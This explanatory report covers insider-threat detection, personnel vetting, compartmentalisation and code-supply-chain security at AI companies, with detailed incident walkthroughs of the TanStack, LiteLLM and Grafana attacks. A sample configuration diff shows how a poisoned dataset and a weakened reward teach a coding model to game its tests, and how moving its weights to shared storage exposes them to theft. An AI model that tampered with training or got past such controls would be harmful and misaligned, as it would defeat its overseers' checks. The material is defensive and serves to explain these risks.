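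The example also assumes that the monitoring runs once. If it flags a random 2 percent of innocent staff each month, about one in five of them will be flagged at least once within a year. Investigators who keep old alerts on file and treat a second alert as confirmation will gradually build cases against innocent employees.

### How detection software performs in tests

Researchers can rarely test these systems on real insiders because companies seldom release their logs, and collecting and labelling them can be prohibitively expensive (*Chimera*, 2025). Most studies instead use a synthetic dataset from CERT, a cybersecurity group at Carnegie Mellon University. The common version, r4.2, simulates 17 months of logins, emails, web visits, file use and memory-stick use by about 1,000 employees, including 70 malicious insiders.

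*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) tested a system on this data that raises an alert only when several kinds of evidence support it. The system produced about six false alarms a day, compared with about 80 under simple rules and thresholds. A stricter baseline produced fewer than one false alarm every two days but found almost no insiders. Even with the most precise version, which used only email, more than three quarters of the flagged days were false alarms.

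Results from a real company would probably be worse. Insiders make up 7 percent of the simulated workforce, seventy times the share in the 4,000-person example, and a larger share of alerts are false when insiders are rarer. According to *OrgForge-IT* (2026), the data also lacks social engineering and trails of data gathered in stages, and it predates the chat threads and pull requests in which developers now do much of their work. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* describes the dataset as real, but it is simulated, so the framework's success on it does not show that the method would work at an actual company.

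*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) made that comparison. On the synthetic CERT data, combining signals produced half as many detections as simpler methods and a fiftieth as many false alarms. A second test used 1.05 billion real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, covering 58 days in 2015, in which a red team (testers who play the attacker) had left 169 known cases. The standard pipelines found none of them, even when allowed 100 false alarms a day. One version with an added neural network raised a single correct alert, with evidence covering 19 of the cases, at 7.5 false alarms a day.

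This test is hard because the logs recorded only logins, while a company can combine them with file transfers, badge scans and travel. It is also an imperfect test of insider detection, because a red team behaves more like an outsider with stolen passwords than like a disgruntled researcher. Even so, it is the only one of these results that comes from real logs, and it is close to a complete failure.

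Logs seem to be more useful once somebody has a reason to search them, as when Google looked for Ding's earlier uploads. A company can investigate well even with poor automatic alerts if it keeps complete records that employees cannot delete.

### Rechecks and departures

A background check can go out of date as people run into debt, fall out with managers, or come under pressure through relatives abroad. Anthropic warns in its filing that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join. The American government traditionally dealt with this by reinvestigating people with security clearances every few years, and has been moving to continuous automated checks of their records. A private company can repeat a search for convictions or undisclosed directorships, but it has no comparable access to intelligence files that might show contact with a foreign intelligence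 service. A recheck also will not reveal a grievance that someone has never expressed.

The weeks around a resignation deserve the closest attention. Analysts at CERT found in 2011 that many insiders who stole their employer's intellectual property took at least some of it within 30 days of leaving. This suggests that when someone resigns, employers should, as a simple precaution, review at least the previous month of that person's file transfers before their last day. At xAI, such a review might have revealed Li's alleged copying two weeks sooner.

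Disabling a departing developer's password may also leave other access open, such as access tokens, cloud keys, shared service accounts and sessions that stay logged in. A program the developer set up may go on running with its own credentials. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ask companies to revoke physical and digital access promptly, recover devices and storage, confirm that the leaver has returned or deleted data in personal accounts, and repeat the terms of any confidentiality agreement. The confirmation depends largely on the leaver's honesty, as it did when Ding signed a statement that he had deleted his files.

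None of these measures erases what a researcher remembers. California voids nearly all agreements not to work for a competitor, so a company there mostly has to rely on confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law, which are enforced after the harm is done. Some former employees may not realise that a technique they use every day belongs to their old employer.

### RAND's personnel measures, level by level

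Brass-Gershovich and colleagues divide these measures among their five levels. The table lists only what each level adds, and its last column is an interpretation of what the measures can realistically do.

| Level | Measures aimed at people | Mainly useful against |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Confidentiality agreements that explicitly cover insights | Misunderstandings about what is secret |
| ISL2 | Structured offboarding; security training; a protected way to report security concerns | Carelessness and forgotten accounts |
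| ISL3 | Screening of new hires in sensitive roles; random spot checks; behaviour analytics | False histories and sudden changes in behaviour |
| ISL4 | Travel approval; relationship reporting; duty rotation and compulsory holidays; review of publications; searches at exits; remote work only from approved offices; surveillance that combines several kinds of record | Recruitment by outsiders and long-running misuse |
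| ISL5 | Staff cleared under one country's system; no remote work on insights; tighter travel limits; possibly housing on site | Foreign intelligence services |

In ISL3 spot checks, someone physically inspects a randomly chosen employee's desk, devices and handling of papers, which covers things no software can record. Random selection also avoids the problem of false alerts, because being picked implies no suspicion.

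Duty rotation and compulsory holidays catch schemes that need upkeep. An administrator who alters records every week to hide an earlier change cannot do so while away from the job, and the person filling in may notice. These measures work better against tampering than against theft, because a thief who has copied the files once has nothing left to maintain.

Relationship reporting has the opposite weakness, because the people it most concerns have the strongest reason to stay silent. It does give honest employees a routine way to mention a worrying contact, and it makes concealment itself a breach. Executives are a particular problem. According to Ma, Jensen Huang lost his position as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after he admitted an affair with a woman whom American officials suspect of informing Beijing. China denies any espionage, and Nvidia's board does not believe that company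 secrets were compromised. O'Neill advises giving other people a way to intervene when the boss will not listen. Huxiu reports that security teams have no veto over executives and that about 90 percent of companies ignore the risk, though that figure is presumably a practitioner's impression.

At ISL4, monitoring also expands to a surveillance programme that combines building entries, trips to high-risk places, unusual meetings, and the content and timing of communications. This would have a better chance of catching a malicious insider than login records alone, but it would require collecting far more information about everyone's life.

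Leading companies appear to be some way from the top of this scale. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that security reviews place OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 for protecting model weights. The scale gives a single grade covering all routes to the weights, digital or physical, so the rating does not show separately how well either company vets its staff.

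### The recruitment of former intelligence officers

AI companies have responded by hiring people who used to do this work for governments. Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence roles in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 by mid-November 2026, according to figures from the workforce-data company Revelio Labs that Ma cites. OpenAI went from nine in 2025 to 22 in 2026, and Nvidia hired 16. Most salaries are between $200,000 and $500,000. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who now runs a risk consultancy, said demand exceeds the supply of people with relevant experience.

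In early 2024 OpenAI advertised for an insider-risk investigator with at least three years' experience, at a salary of $140,000 to $275,000. In 2026 it advertised for a senior investigator with at least eight years' experience and an American security clearance, at a base salary of $230,400 to $500,000. The senior investigator had to be able to search monitoring data without help and run inquiries lasting months. Huxiu, which compares the two advertisements, adds that the investigator must work with the legal and personnel departments and sometimes with the police.

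OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and in August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security. Constantin, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic has hired from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own staff. OpenAI has put up turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices, and at Meta even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab.

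These figures measure effort, not whether the companies catch more insiders. A former intelligence officer knows how foreign services choose and approach people, which few software engineers do. But that officer learned the trade in agencies that can require staff to take lie detector tests, disclose their finances and be checked against secret files. Companies have few of those powers. Government help could fill part of the gap, though some executives complain that it is often one-sided (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington’s defenses against tech espionage*).

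An earlier report of tighter vetting at OpenAI also shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge such efforts. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (July 2025) relayed a report that the company had strengthened its vetting of staff. Alfozan joined that month. The new checks may not have covered him, and an applicant with a clean record would have passed them anyway.

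### Nationality

The measure most open to abuse is the ISL5 rule that restricts the most sensitive insights to people cleared under one national system, with no routine access for foreign nationals. Many AI researchers in the United States were born elsewhere, so a company that applied the rule widely would lose a large part of its staff. Suspicion can also spread well beyond the few jobs the rule is meant for. Days after Alfozan's arrest, the conservative blog Hot Air ran an opinion piece titled *How Many Foreign Workers at US AI Firms Are Spies?* (Sexton, 2026), though one engineer's arrest is not enough evidence to estimate that number.

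Malicious insiders are so rare that excluding foreign nationals is hard to justify, even though the argument for it is serious. Foreign governments do pressure their citizens abroad, often through family at home, and an employee with relatives under such a government is easier to coerce than one without. But suppose that half of the 4,000 employees in the earlier example are foreign nationals, and that they include three of the four insiders. Foreign nationals would then be three times as likely as citizens to be malicious, and 1,997 of the 2,000 would still be innocent. Excluding them all would also leave the fourth insider in place, with fewer colleagues to notice what that person does.

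American law also limits the practice. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, except in jobs that require a government clearance. Immigration law forbids them to prefer citizens over most permanent residents and refugees, unless a law or government contract requires it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that their rule may need coordination with government vetting. A company without government backing faces less legal risk if it applies the same checks to everyone in a sensitive role and offers help to employees who come under pressure from abroad.

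### Privacy and employment law

American employers have wide freedom to monitor company devices and accounts, especially if they tell staff beforehand. Some states, including New York, require written notice. The rules for background checks are stricter. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer that buys a report on an applicant needs the applicant's written permission and must give them a copy before rejecting them because of it.

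Under the General Data Protection Regulation, European employers need a legal basis for monitoring staff and may collect only what the monitoring's purpose requires. An employee's consent rarely counts as a legal basis, because few people feel free to refuse their employer. Employers may check criminal records only where the law specifically authorises it. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had failed to protect an employee whose company read his messages, partly because the national courts had not established whether the company had warned him of the extent of the monitoring. In Germany, a works council must agree before an employer introduces technology that can monitor behaviour.

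A company with offices in San Francisco and Munich therefore can't simply run the same surveillance programme in both. Combining data on every employee's travel, meetings and message content, as envisaged in ISL4, would be difficult to defend in Europe. A narrower programme would be easier to defend. It would cover only people who handle the most sensitive work, hide names from analysts until an alert passes the first check, require a second person to approve the identification, and delete the records of those cleared. These limits also make sense because few alerts reveal a real threat, so nearly everyone whose data an analyst opens will be innocent.

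### Whistleblowers and lost recruits

Monitoring that catches an engineer sending a training recipe to a rival also catches one sending evidence of danger to a regulator. Staff know this, so some may keep quiet. The effect is hard to measure because unreported concerns leave no record. Companies have also used exit terms to discourage criticism. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit documents allowed it to cancel the vested shares of departing employees who refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. It dropped the terms after journalists reported them.

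RAND includes whistleblower protection as early as ISL2. This helps security because colleagues may notice things that software can't. The measure covers security concerns, including abuses by insiders, but not a researcher's worry that a model is unsafe. The law fills some of this gap. America's Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but not people who send the same document to a journalist or an outside researcher. The European Union's whistleblower directive requires companies with 50 or more workers to provide a reporting channel and forbids retaliation. A channel is more credible if the security team cannot see who uses it, and if someone outside that team reviews any investigation of an employee who has raised a concern.

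Measures that hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture were highly controversial among RAND's experts. The experts generally agreed that the threat was real and that strong security was expensive, but disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets justified the expense. Such measures could also hurt recruitment, since a researcher with several offers may well decline one that involves travel permits, bag searches and questions about a new partner.

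Losing that researcher can itself weaken security. If strict rules drive an experienced employee to a competitor with looser ones, the employee takes their insight along, for the most part legally and without setting off any alert. This is a good reason to apply the harshest measures only to the small number of people who know a whole recipe, and to keep that number small.

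## How are source code, configurations and credentials protected?

If a company applies its strictest rules only to the few people who know a whole training recipe, it also has to stop everyone else from looking the recipe up. That depends mostly on the permissions in its code repositories, which can control reading and changing code separately. For example, a company might let every engineer read a data-loading library but let only three change it.

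### Who can read the code

Access by role alone is too coarse for research code, since two people with the title "research engineer" may work on unrelated projects. Companies therefore have the server check both the account holder's role and whether they are on the project's list. At ISL3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add just-in-time access, which gives an engineer extra permissions for one task and removes them afterwards.

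How finely a company can apply such rules depends on how it stores its code. Some companies keep nearly all of it in one repository, called a monorepo, where engineers can search everything, reuse each other's work and update a shared function everywhere in a single change. But in Git, the system most developers use, read permission generally covers a whole repository, including its history. With separate repositories, a company can choose who reads each one, but somebody has to keep all the access lists up to date, and a change that touches five repositories needs five coordinated reviews.

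OpenAI has used both arrangements. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a reprint of Reuters' reporting, cites five people familiar with the company's practices. They said OpenAI kept most of its code in a monorepo, where anyone with access could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred attackers, but AI agents can now search that much material. The same people said OpenAI had kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-hosting service, and in the chat program Slack.

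OpenAI replied that it holds much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo does not contain all its code, the weights or other critical details of its models. One of the five sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. The two accounts are compatible, since a monorepo can expose many projects without exposing the most valuable ones. Outsiders can't tell how much know-how useful to a thief remains in the shared part.

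Splitting code across repositories also gives little protection if one credential opens all of them. In May 2026 an attacker used one stolen credential to copy all the repositories of Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. The same month, GitHub had about 3,800 of its own private repositories stolen after an employee installed a malicious editor extension, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub, Grafana Labs breaches traced back to TanStack supply chain compromise*.

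### Blocking and tracing copies

Data loss prevention works less well for source code than for data such as customer records, because developers routinely copy whole repositories to their laptops. At ISL3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend labelling sensitive files and having the operating system restrict where they can go. At ISL4, if a researcher saves an extract from a labelled file, the system also labels the extract and stops it from leaving without a logged exemption.

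Labels that spread from a file to others derived from it might have caught the PDFs that Linwei Ding made from Google's files. But a photograph of a screen wouldn't carry the label. Labels may also spread too far. After a week of work on labelled files, much of a researcher's laptop could be labelled, and security staff who approve dozens of exemptions a day will soon stop reading the requests.

Other measures help identify the leaker afterwards. The canary traps described earlier alter details in the text. Fingerprinting, also at ISL4, leaves the content accurate and puts a unique marker in each recipient's copy. Retyping the text removes a marker hidden in spacing or file properties.

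A company can also plant a decoy, such as a document about an invented project that contains a working-looking access key. The key opens nothing, but raises an alarm when someone tries it. Because employees have almost no innocent reason to use such a key, decoys largely avoid the false alarms that hamper behaviour analytics. Take the earlier company with 4,000 employees, four of them malicious, and suppose the decoy catches only one of the four, along with 0.01 percent of the innocent staff. The chance that a person it flags is malicious is then

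1 / (1 + 0.0001 × 3,996) = 0.71, or 71 percent,

compared with 4 percent for the monitoring software. The price is that it misses three insiders, including anyone who copies real files and never touches the decoy.

### Compartments, from ISL2 to ISL5

Compartmentalisation extends the same principle beyond repositories to documents, conversations and people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat it as the main way to organise the protection of insights. It limits what a thief gains from one account and reduces the number of people who know everything. A company might, for example, separate new model architectures from data-processing techniques, or research prototypes from production systems.

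In their hypothetical company, an honest researcher who selects training data needs to know how the savings from another team's secret recipe depend on the data mixture.

| Level | What enforces the boundary | How the researcher gets her answer |
|---|---|---|
| ISL2 | Managers' judgement and company custom | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary |
| ISL3 | Named compartments with codewords, separate confidentiality agreements, automatic access checks and logs of transfers | A member of the other compartment writes a summary that omits the techniques, and sends it through a monitored channel |
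| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys, labels that spread to derived files, and independent tests of each boundary | Two authorised people approve the summary, which carries a marker unique to her copy |
| ISL5 | Separate buildings, staff and suppliers | She does not know who works in the other compartment; administrators pass on her request, and two people carry the answer over on a storage device |

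The step from ISL2 to ISL3 matters most against the attackers that companies face most often. At ISL2, each manager has to remember to enforce the boundary, and a colleague can persuade them not to. At ISL3, the server blocks unauthorized access, and its logs can be used to detect one person collecting material from several compartments. ISL4 adds protection against administrators, who could otherwise read everything on the machines they run.

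The main objection is that compartments slow research and hide problems. The researcher in the example gets an answer only to the question she asked. If she could read the recipe, she might notice that one of its settings discards the data she has been collecting, or that the other team is repeating an experiment that failed in hers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers often need to combine insights from several fields, which makes ISL5's ban on working in more than one top compartment particularly hard to apply. Having fewer readers also makes it less likely that someone will spot a bug, a backdoor or a safety problem. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" amid such tense competition.

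A company can leave most of its code, such as data loaders, test tools and plotting scripts, open to everyone and put the files that contain the recipe in a small compartment. A few reviewers from outside the team, including someone responsible for safety, can have standing access to look for mistakes. The company can also estimate beforehand what it would lose by restricting access, by using its access logs to count how often people open sensitive repositories outside their own projects and asking some of them what they gained.

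This answers the objection reasonably well for ISL2 and ISL3, where a researcher with a good reason can get access within a day. It works less well for ISL4 and ISL5, where every exchange takes several people's time, so staff will probably stop asking minor questions. Some useful discoveries start with minor questions, and the unasked ones won't appear in any log.

### Who can change the code

Companies use protected branches to ensure that changes are reviewed. A branch is one line of a repository's history. A developer puts an edit on a separate branch, and the server accepts it into the protected one only after the tests pass and a second person approves. For sensitive files, the company can specify who that second person must be. The server should cancel the approval if a new edit arrives afterward, because otherwise the author could add something harmful after the review.

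Review depends on knowing who made a change, but Git lets anyone enter any name as a change's author. With signed commits, the developer's machine signs each change with a private key, and the server checks the signature. This stops an outsider from passing off a change as a colleague's. Malware on the colleague's laptop can still sign changes if the key is stored there, so some companies keep keys on a hardware device that the developer has to touch for each signature.

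An attacker who controls the build pipeline can produce a malicious program even from reviewed source code. Reproducible builds, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include at ISL4, address this by ensuring that the same source and instructions always produce an identical file. A second, independent machine can then repeat the build and compare the results. Developers have to eliminate differences between builds, such as changes in timestamps or the order in which the system lists files. The method does not extend easily to the model itself, because large training runs rarely produce identical weights twice. Parallel processors add numbers in varying orders, which changes the rounding.

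A provenance attestation is a signed record of which source and pipeline produced a file. Before installing a program, a company can check that the record names the repository and pipeline it expects. The attestation shows where the program came from but does not show that it is safe. In May 2026 attackers got malicious code into the genuine pipeline of TanStack, a popular set of web-development tools, and released infected packages with valid attestations. Security Boulevard's *the tanstack npm supply chain attack that hit 170 packages* (2026) calls this the first documented case of a self-spreading attack releasing packages with valid attestations.

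### Why one line of configuration matters

In much ordinary software, a wrong setting makes a program crash or misbehave visibly. In AI work, a configuration decides what the model learns, and a training job with the wrong setting may run for weeks and produce a model that seems to work. Suppose a company is training a model to write programs, and rewards it when those programs pass a set of tests. Someone proposes a change titled "update data mixture", in which a minus marks an old line and a plus marks its replacement:

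```
  run:      coder-v7
- data:     approved/code-mix-12
+ data:     approved/code-mix-12b
- reward:   all_tests_pass
+ reward:   any_test_passes
- save_to:  restricted/coder-v7
+ save_to:  shared/coder-v7
```

The new data folder contains the old data plus a few thousand poisoned examples. The new reward function gives full marks to a program that passes one test out of twenty, so the model learns to write code that looks finished but mostly fails. The reward curve will look better because the reward is easier to earn. The last change saves the weights where anyone with access to shared storage can steal them. The main training code stays the same, and all its tests still pass.

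A careful reviewer would ask why an update to the data mixture also changes the reward and the storage location. The company can catch such changes more reliably by requiring approval from the people responsible for rewards and for storage, and by automatically checking each name. Here the check would report that nobody has registered "code-mix-12b" as an approved dataset, and that weights may not go to shared storage.

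Reviewing the configuration file leaves two gaps. A reviewer sees the dataset's name but not its contents, so an attacker who can edit the data behind "code-mix-12" doesn't need to change the configuration. The configuration can include a hash, a short number computed from the data that changes if the data does, and the job can stop at launch if the data doesn't match it. Researchers also often override settings when they launch a job, and the cluster then runs settings that differ from the approved file. For important runs, the cluster should accept only approved settings and keep a record of the ones it used.

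A bad setting can take effect without an obvious failure, as a harmless accident showed in January 2026. Developers of LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to many companies' AI models, merged a badly formatted entry into its list of model prices. The program fell back on an old copy of the list instead of stopping with an error. According to LiteLLM, some users lost cost tracking for newer models for about 20 minutes. A training job that fell back on an old dataset in the same way could run much longer before anyone noticed.

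### Finding and replacing secrets

Configurations also often contain secrets. Scanning software searches code for the fixed prefixes that many services give their keys and for long strings that look random. It is best to scan before a change reaches the server, because Git keeps old versions, and a key deleted from the latest version remains in the history. Companies should also scan existing history, chat messages and build logs.

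Scanners that look for leaked secrets can't detect the use of a default key that was always public. An installation of LiteLLM typically holds a company's keys to several AI providers. In *Off Guard*, Shriki (2026) examined roughly 3,000 LiteLLM installations reachable from the internet and found that nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login.

Once a secret leaks, the company has to rotate it, which means creating a replacement, giving it to every program that needs it and revoking the old one. The hard part is knowing which secrets an attacker could have reached. Grafana Labs rotated credentials after the TanStack attack reached its build machines on May 11, 2026, and believed it had replaced them all, but it had missed one that belonged to an automated account. According to Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026),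 an attacker first used the credential on May 14, began copying repositories six hours later and published a ransom demand on the evening of May 15. The security team learned of the demand the next morning, and Grafana refused to pay.

This time the company suspended all its GitHub applications within four hours of confirming the compromise. It then spent about another day replacing every other credential the attacker might have reached, not just those known to have leaked. This is more disruptive than replacing selected credentials, but safer when nobody knows exactly what the attacker saw.

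Checking for tampering took much longer than the theft. Engineers froze non-critical changes from May 18 and began lifting the freeze on May 26. They scanned 1,200 repositories and carried out 2,300 reviews of changes in one critical repository. Grafana says the attacker did not alter its codebase, although its timeline includes commits by the attacker and changes that engineers reverted. The security firm Mandiant reached a narrower conclusion, finding no evidence of tampering in public repositories or in production code that reached users.

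Rotating credentials while malware is still running can also do damage. According to Security Boulevard, malware from the TanStack attack checked every 60 seconds whether the stolen GitHub token still worked, and deleted the user's files if it did not. Staff facing such malware should disconnect the machine and stop the malicious program before revoking the token.

The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026) reports that on May 22 an attacker used a former employee's GitHub token to copy about 170 private repositories from CrowdSec, a French security company. CrowdSec had closed his other accounts but kept his GitHub access open so that he could finish some work. It traces the token to the TanStack attack, which it says had compromised his laptop. The company closed the account three days after the copying, but learned of the theft only when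 the code appeared on a forum in September. The logs it could check showed no trace of the token. If CrowdSec had limited his access to the one project he was finishing, far less would have been exposed.

CrowdSec says the attacker changed no code. The leak did reveal the company's thresholds for putting an internet address on its blocklist, but it can change those thresholds and often does. An AI company can't limit the damage from a stolen training recipe this way, because the recipe stays useful to a rival even after the company changes its passwords.

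Short-lived credentials reduce the harm when someone forgets to rotate a credential. A program proves its identity to a central service and receives a token that works for perhaps an hour, for one task, so it doesn't need to store a permanent key. At Grafana, 60 hours passed between the malware's first run and the first use of the missed credential. At CrowdSec, the copying happened 11 days after the infected packages appeared. An hour-long token would have expired in both cases, unless the attacker could renew it. Grafana has since introduced a service that issues such tokens. Short-lived tokens help less while malware is still running on a developer's machine, because it can steal each new one.

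### The October attack on LiteLLM

The attack on LiteLLM in October 2026 got past nearly all of these controls. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) describes it from the company's side. On May 27, someone at LiteLLM published a configuration file that contained the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. Colleagues soon noticed, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation. But nobody revoked the master key, and it still worked four and a half months later.

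The agent system held a GitHub token so that its agents could propose code changes. A restricted account would have been enough for that, but the token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and had all the owner's permissions. On October 10, an attacker used the master key to take the token. GitHub treated the token as having already passed two-factor authentication, so it did not ask for a second proof of identity before sensitive actions.

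That evening the attacker added code to temporary branches. The build pipeline ran the code, which sent out the pipeline's stored secrets, including tokens belonging to two engineers. The attacker deleted the records of these runs minutes later, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). Protecting the main branch does not prevent this kind of theft, because a pipeline may run code from any branch. The pipeline should release its secrets only to code that has passed review.

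On October 21 the attacker tried to make the release system fetch its code from "Berri-AI/litellm", a copy of the real "BerriAI/litellm" with a hyphen added to the name. The required approvals blocked the change, so the attacker used the owner's token to turn off the protection. The attacker then started the release with one engineer's stolen token and approved it with the other's. Normally the approval had to come from a special account tied to a physical device in the office, but LiteLLM had relaxed this rule earlier that week to publish fixes faster.

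The malicious version of LiteLLM went out at about 11:40 UTC, before 5 a.m. in California. An outside researcher reported it at 12:06, LiteLLM's staff became aware of it shortly before 13:00, and the Python package index blocked it at 13:23. The security company Wiz estimated that users had downloaded it about 49,000 times by then (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). The attacker was trying stolen cloud credentials within hours, but by late October no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release.

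After an attack in March, LiteLLM separated testing from release and stopped using long-lived credentials to publish. These measures make it harder to steal a publishing key, but the October attacker didn't need one because LiteLLM's own pipeline built, signed and published the malware. In November, LiteLLM also stopped signing releases with a stored key, but this change would not have prevented the October attack either.

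Some other controls might have helped. Revoking the master key in May would have been the easiest. Short-lived GitHub tokens alone would not have been enough, because the attacker could have used the master key to get a new one from the agent system. An independent rebuild from the real repository would have produced a different file. A provenance check could have caught the extra hyphen if the attestation recorded where the pipeline fetched the code as well as where the pipeline ran. If anyone had been awake to read it, an alert that someone had disabled branch protection would have given staff at least half an hour to act before publication.

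Two-person approval failed because the system counted two tokens as two people. The office device would have been harder to fake, but Jensen and Wang concede that an attacker with the owner's token could have removed that requirement too. A company can reduce this weakness by requiring two owners, each with a hardware key, to approve any change that relaxes a rule, or by placing the final approval in a system that the repository's owners do not control.

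### Releasing the source by accident

Companies sometimes publish their own code by mistake. On March 31, 2026, Anthropic released version 2.1.88 of Claude Code, its programming agent, through npm, the main public store of JavaScript packages. The package included a source map, a file developers use to translate a finished program's compressed code back into the original. Botmonster Tech's *The Claude Code source leak* (2026) reports that the 59.8-megabyte map contained 512,000 lines of readable code in 1,906 files, and attributes the leak to one missing line in a build configuration. The code was for the program that runs on users' computers, not the model behind it.

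People copied the code thousands of times within hours, and other developers soon published a rewrite in different programming languages. Anthropic could not undo the leak the way it could have revoked a leaked key. Limits on who could read the repository did not prevent the leak, because the release process sent the code to everyone.

If a missing line was the cause, ordinary review would have had trouble catching it, because reviewers mostly look at changed lines. An automatic check of the finished package is a better safeguard. It can compare the package with a list of permitted files, reject source maps, and hold any release that is tens of megabytes larger than the last one.

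## How do attackers take over a developer's machine?

The thefts at Grafana Labs and CrowdSec both began when a machine installed an infected software package. Developers are unusual targets because their job involves running strangers' code. An accountant may use the same ten company-approved programs for years, but when a developer types one command, a package manager such as npm downloads the requested library, its dependencies and their dependencies, often several hundred packages. Many of these packages contain scripts that run during installation, with the developer's permissions, before anyone has looked at the code.

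A developer can install an infected version without choosing it, because project files often accept any compatible newer release so that bug fixes arrive automatically. In an attack on May 19, 2026, the attacker numbered a malicious release of a data-visualisation library 2.4.0 when the latest real release was 2.2.0, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Any project that accepted newer 2.x versions would fetch the malicious release at the next install.

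Developers also keep secrets on disk. The command-line tools for GitHub, npm and the cloud providers save tokens in files at standard locations so that developers don't have to log in for every command. Malware can search those locations too. Shai-Hulud, a family of self-spreading malware, checks 469 of them, including the settings of AI tools, according to The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means* (2026). Moving secrets into a password manager helps less if the manager is unlocked. The malware of May 19 queried 1Password, Bitwarden and two other managers through their command-line programs. An attacker with stolen tokens can move from one system to the next without breaking into another machine.

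### The TanStack attack, step by step

On May 11, 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of each of 42 TanStack packages without first stealing anyone's password. TanStack's *Postmortem* attributes the attack to three weaknesses in how the project used GitHub's build service, none of which would have been enough alone.

Anyone can copy a public GitHub repository and propose a change to it. GitHub can hold back a newcomer's code until a maintainer approves running it, but one of TanStack's automatic jobs used a setting exempt from this approval. The job measured how each proposal affected the size of TanStack's software. At 10:49 UTC the attacker opened a proposal titled "WIP: simplify history build", and 22 minutes later added malicious code to it. The job ran this code when it built the proposal. The attacker had listed the malicious change's author as "claude", the name of Anthropic's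 AI model, which was not involved.

The job had no permission to change TanStack's source code, but it could write to a cache that it shared with the release pipeline. The cache stores downloaded packages so that the pipeline doesn't have to fetch them each time. Whoever set up the job had tried to make it read-only, but GitHub's permission setting does not cover the cache. The attacker's code saved a poisoned copy under the name that the release pipeline would look up, which anyone could work out from a public file. Two minutes later the attacker emptied the proposal, closed it and deleted the branch, so a maintainer who looked at it afterwards would have seen no changes.

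The poisoned cache then sat unused for nearly eight hours. At 19:15 a maintainer accepted an unrelated fix from another contributor, which started the release pipeline. The pipeline loaded the cache and ran the attacker's programs. TanStack's pipeline used a short-lived npm token issued for each run instead of storing a permanent key that could be forgotten. The malware read this token from the pipeline's memory and used it at once, so its short lifetime gave no protection. The first malicious packages reached npm at 19:20, and a second run of the pipeline released more at 19:26.

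The malware also made the pipeline's tests fail. TanStack counts this as luck, because a more careful attacker might have published unnoticed for hours longer. TanStack's own systems raised no alarm, and an outside researcher reported the packages at about 19:50, half an hour after the first release. The project could not withdraw most of them, because npm does not let maintainers delete packages that other packages depend on. Developers could still install those packages until npm's staff removed them.

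A single install command was enough to infect a laptop. Npm fetched the infected package and an extra component from the attacker's copy of TanStack's repository. The component appeared to come from TanStack's own repository because GitHub stores a repository and its copies together and can show a file from one under the address of the other. The package listed this component as optional, so npm would not report an error if it failed, and the developer saw an ordinary installation. Meanwhile, a script collected cloud and GitHub tokens, npm keys and the private keys that developers use to log in to servers. It sent them through the file-sharing servers of Session, an encrypted messenger. The attacker used no server of their own, so a company would have had to block Session to stop the transfer.

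The script then listed the other packages the victim maintained and republished them with the same malware. By the end of the day, Unit 42 had counted 373 malicious versions of 169 npm packages, and there were more in Python's package index. The compromised packages included the official TypeScript client of Mistral AI, a French company that trains large models, and 57 packages from the automation company UiPath.

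The number of machines that installed the malware is uncertain. Unit 42's estimate of 520 million downloads "in the affected window" is too high to be the number of infected installs. The most popular TanStack package it names has about 12.7 million downloads a week. At that rate, the package would have had about 38,000 downloads in the half hour before the outside report, many of them of older, clean versions. Unit 42's figure presumably adds up the ordinary downloads of all the affected packages.

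TanStack removed the unsafe setting, emptied its caches and tightened its publishing controls, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026).

### Two devices at OpenAI

Two days after the attack, OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) disclosed that the malware had affected two employees' devices. The company had seen unauthorised access to some internal source code repositories that these employees could open, and attempts to extract credentials from them. It confirmed that the attacker had taken "limited credential material" from the repositories, but no other information or code.

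OpenAI found no evidence that the attacker had accessed user data, compromised production systems or intellectual property, or altered its software. It also found no evidence that anyone had misused the stolen credentials or broken in again. It isolated the devices, ended the employees' sessions, replaced all credentials in the affected repositories, temporarily restricted code deployment and hired an outside forensics firm.

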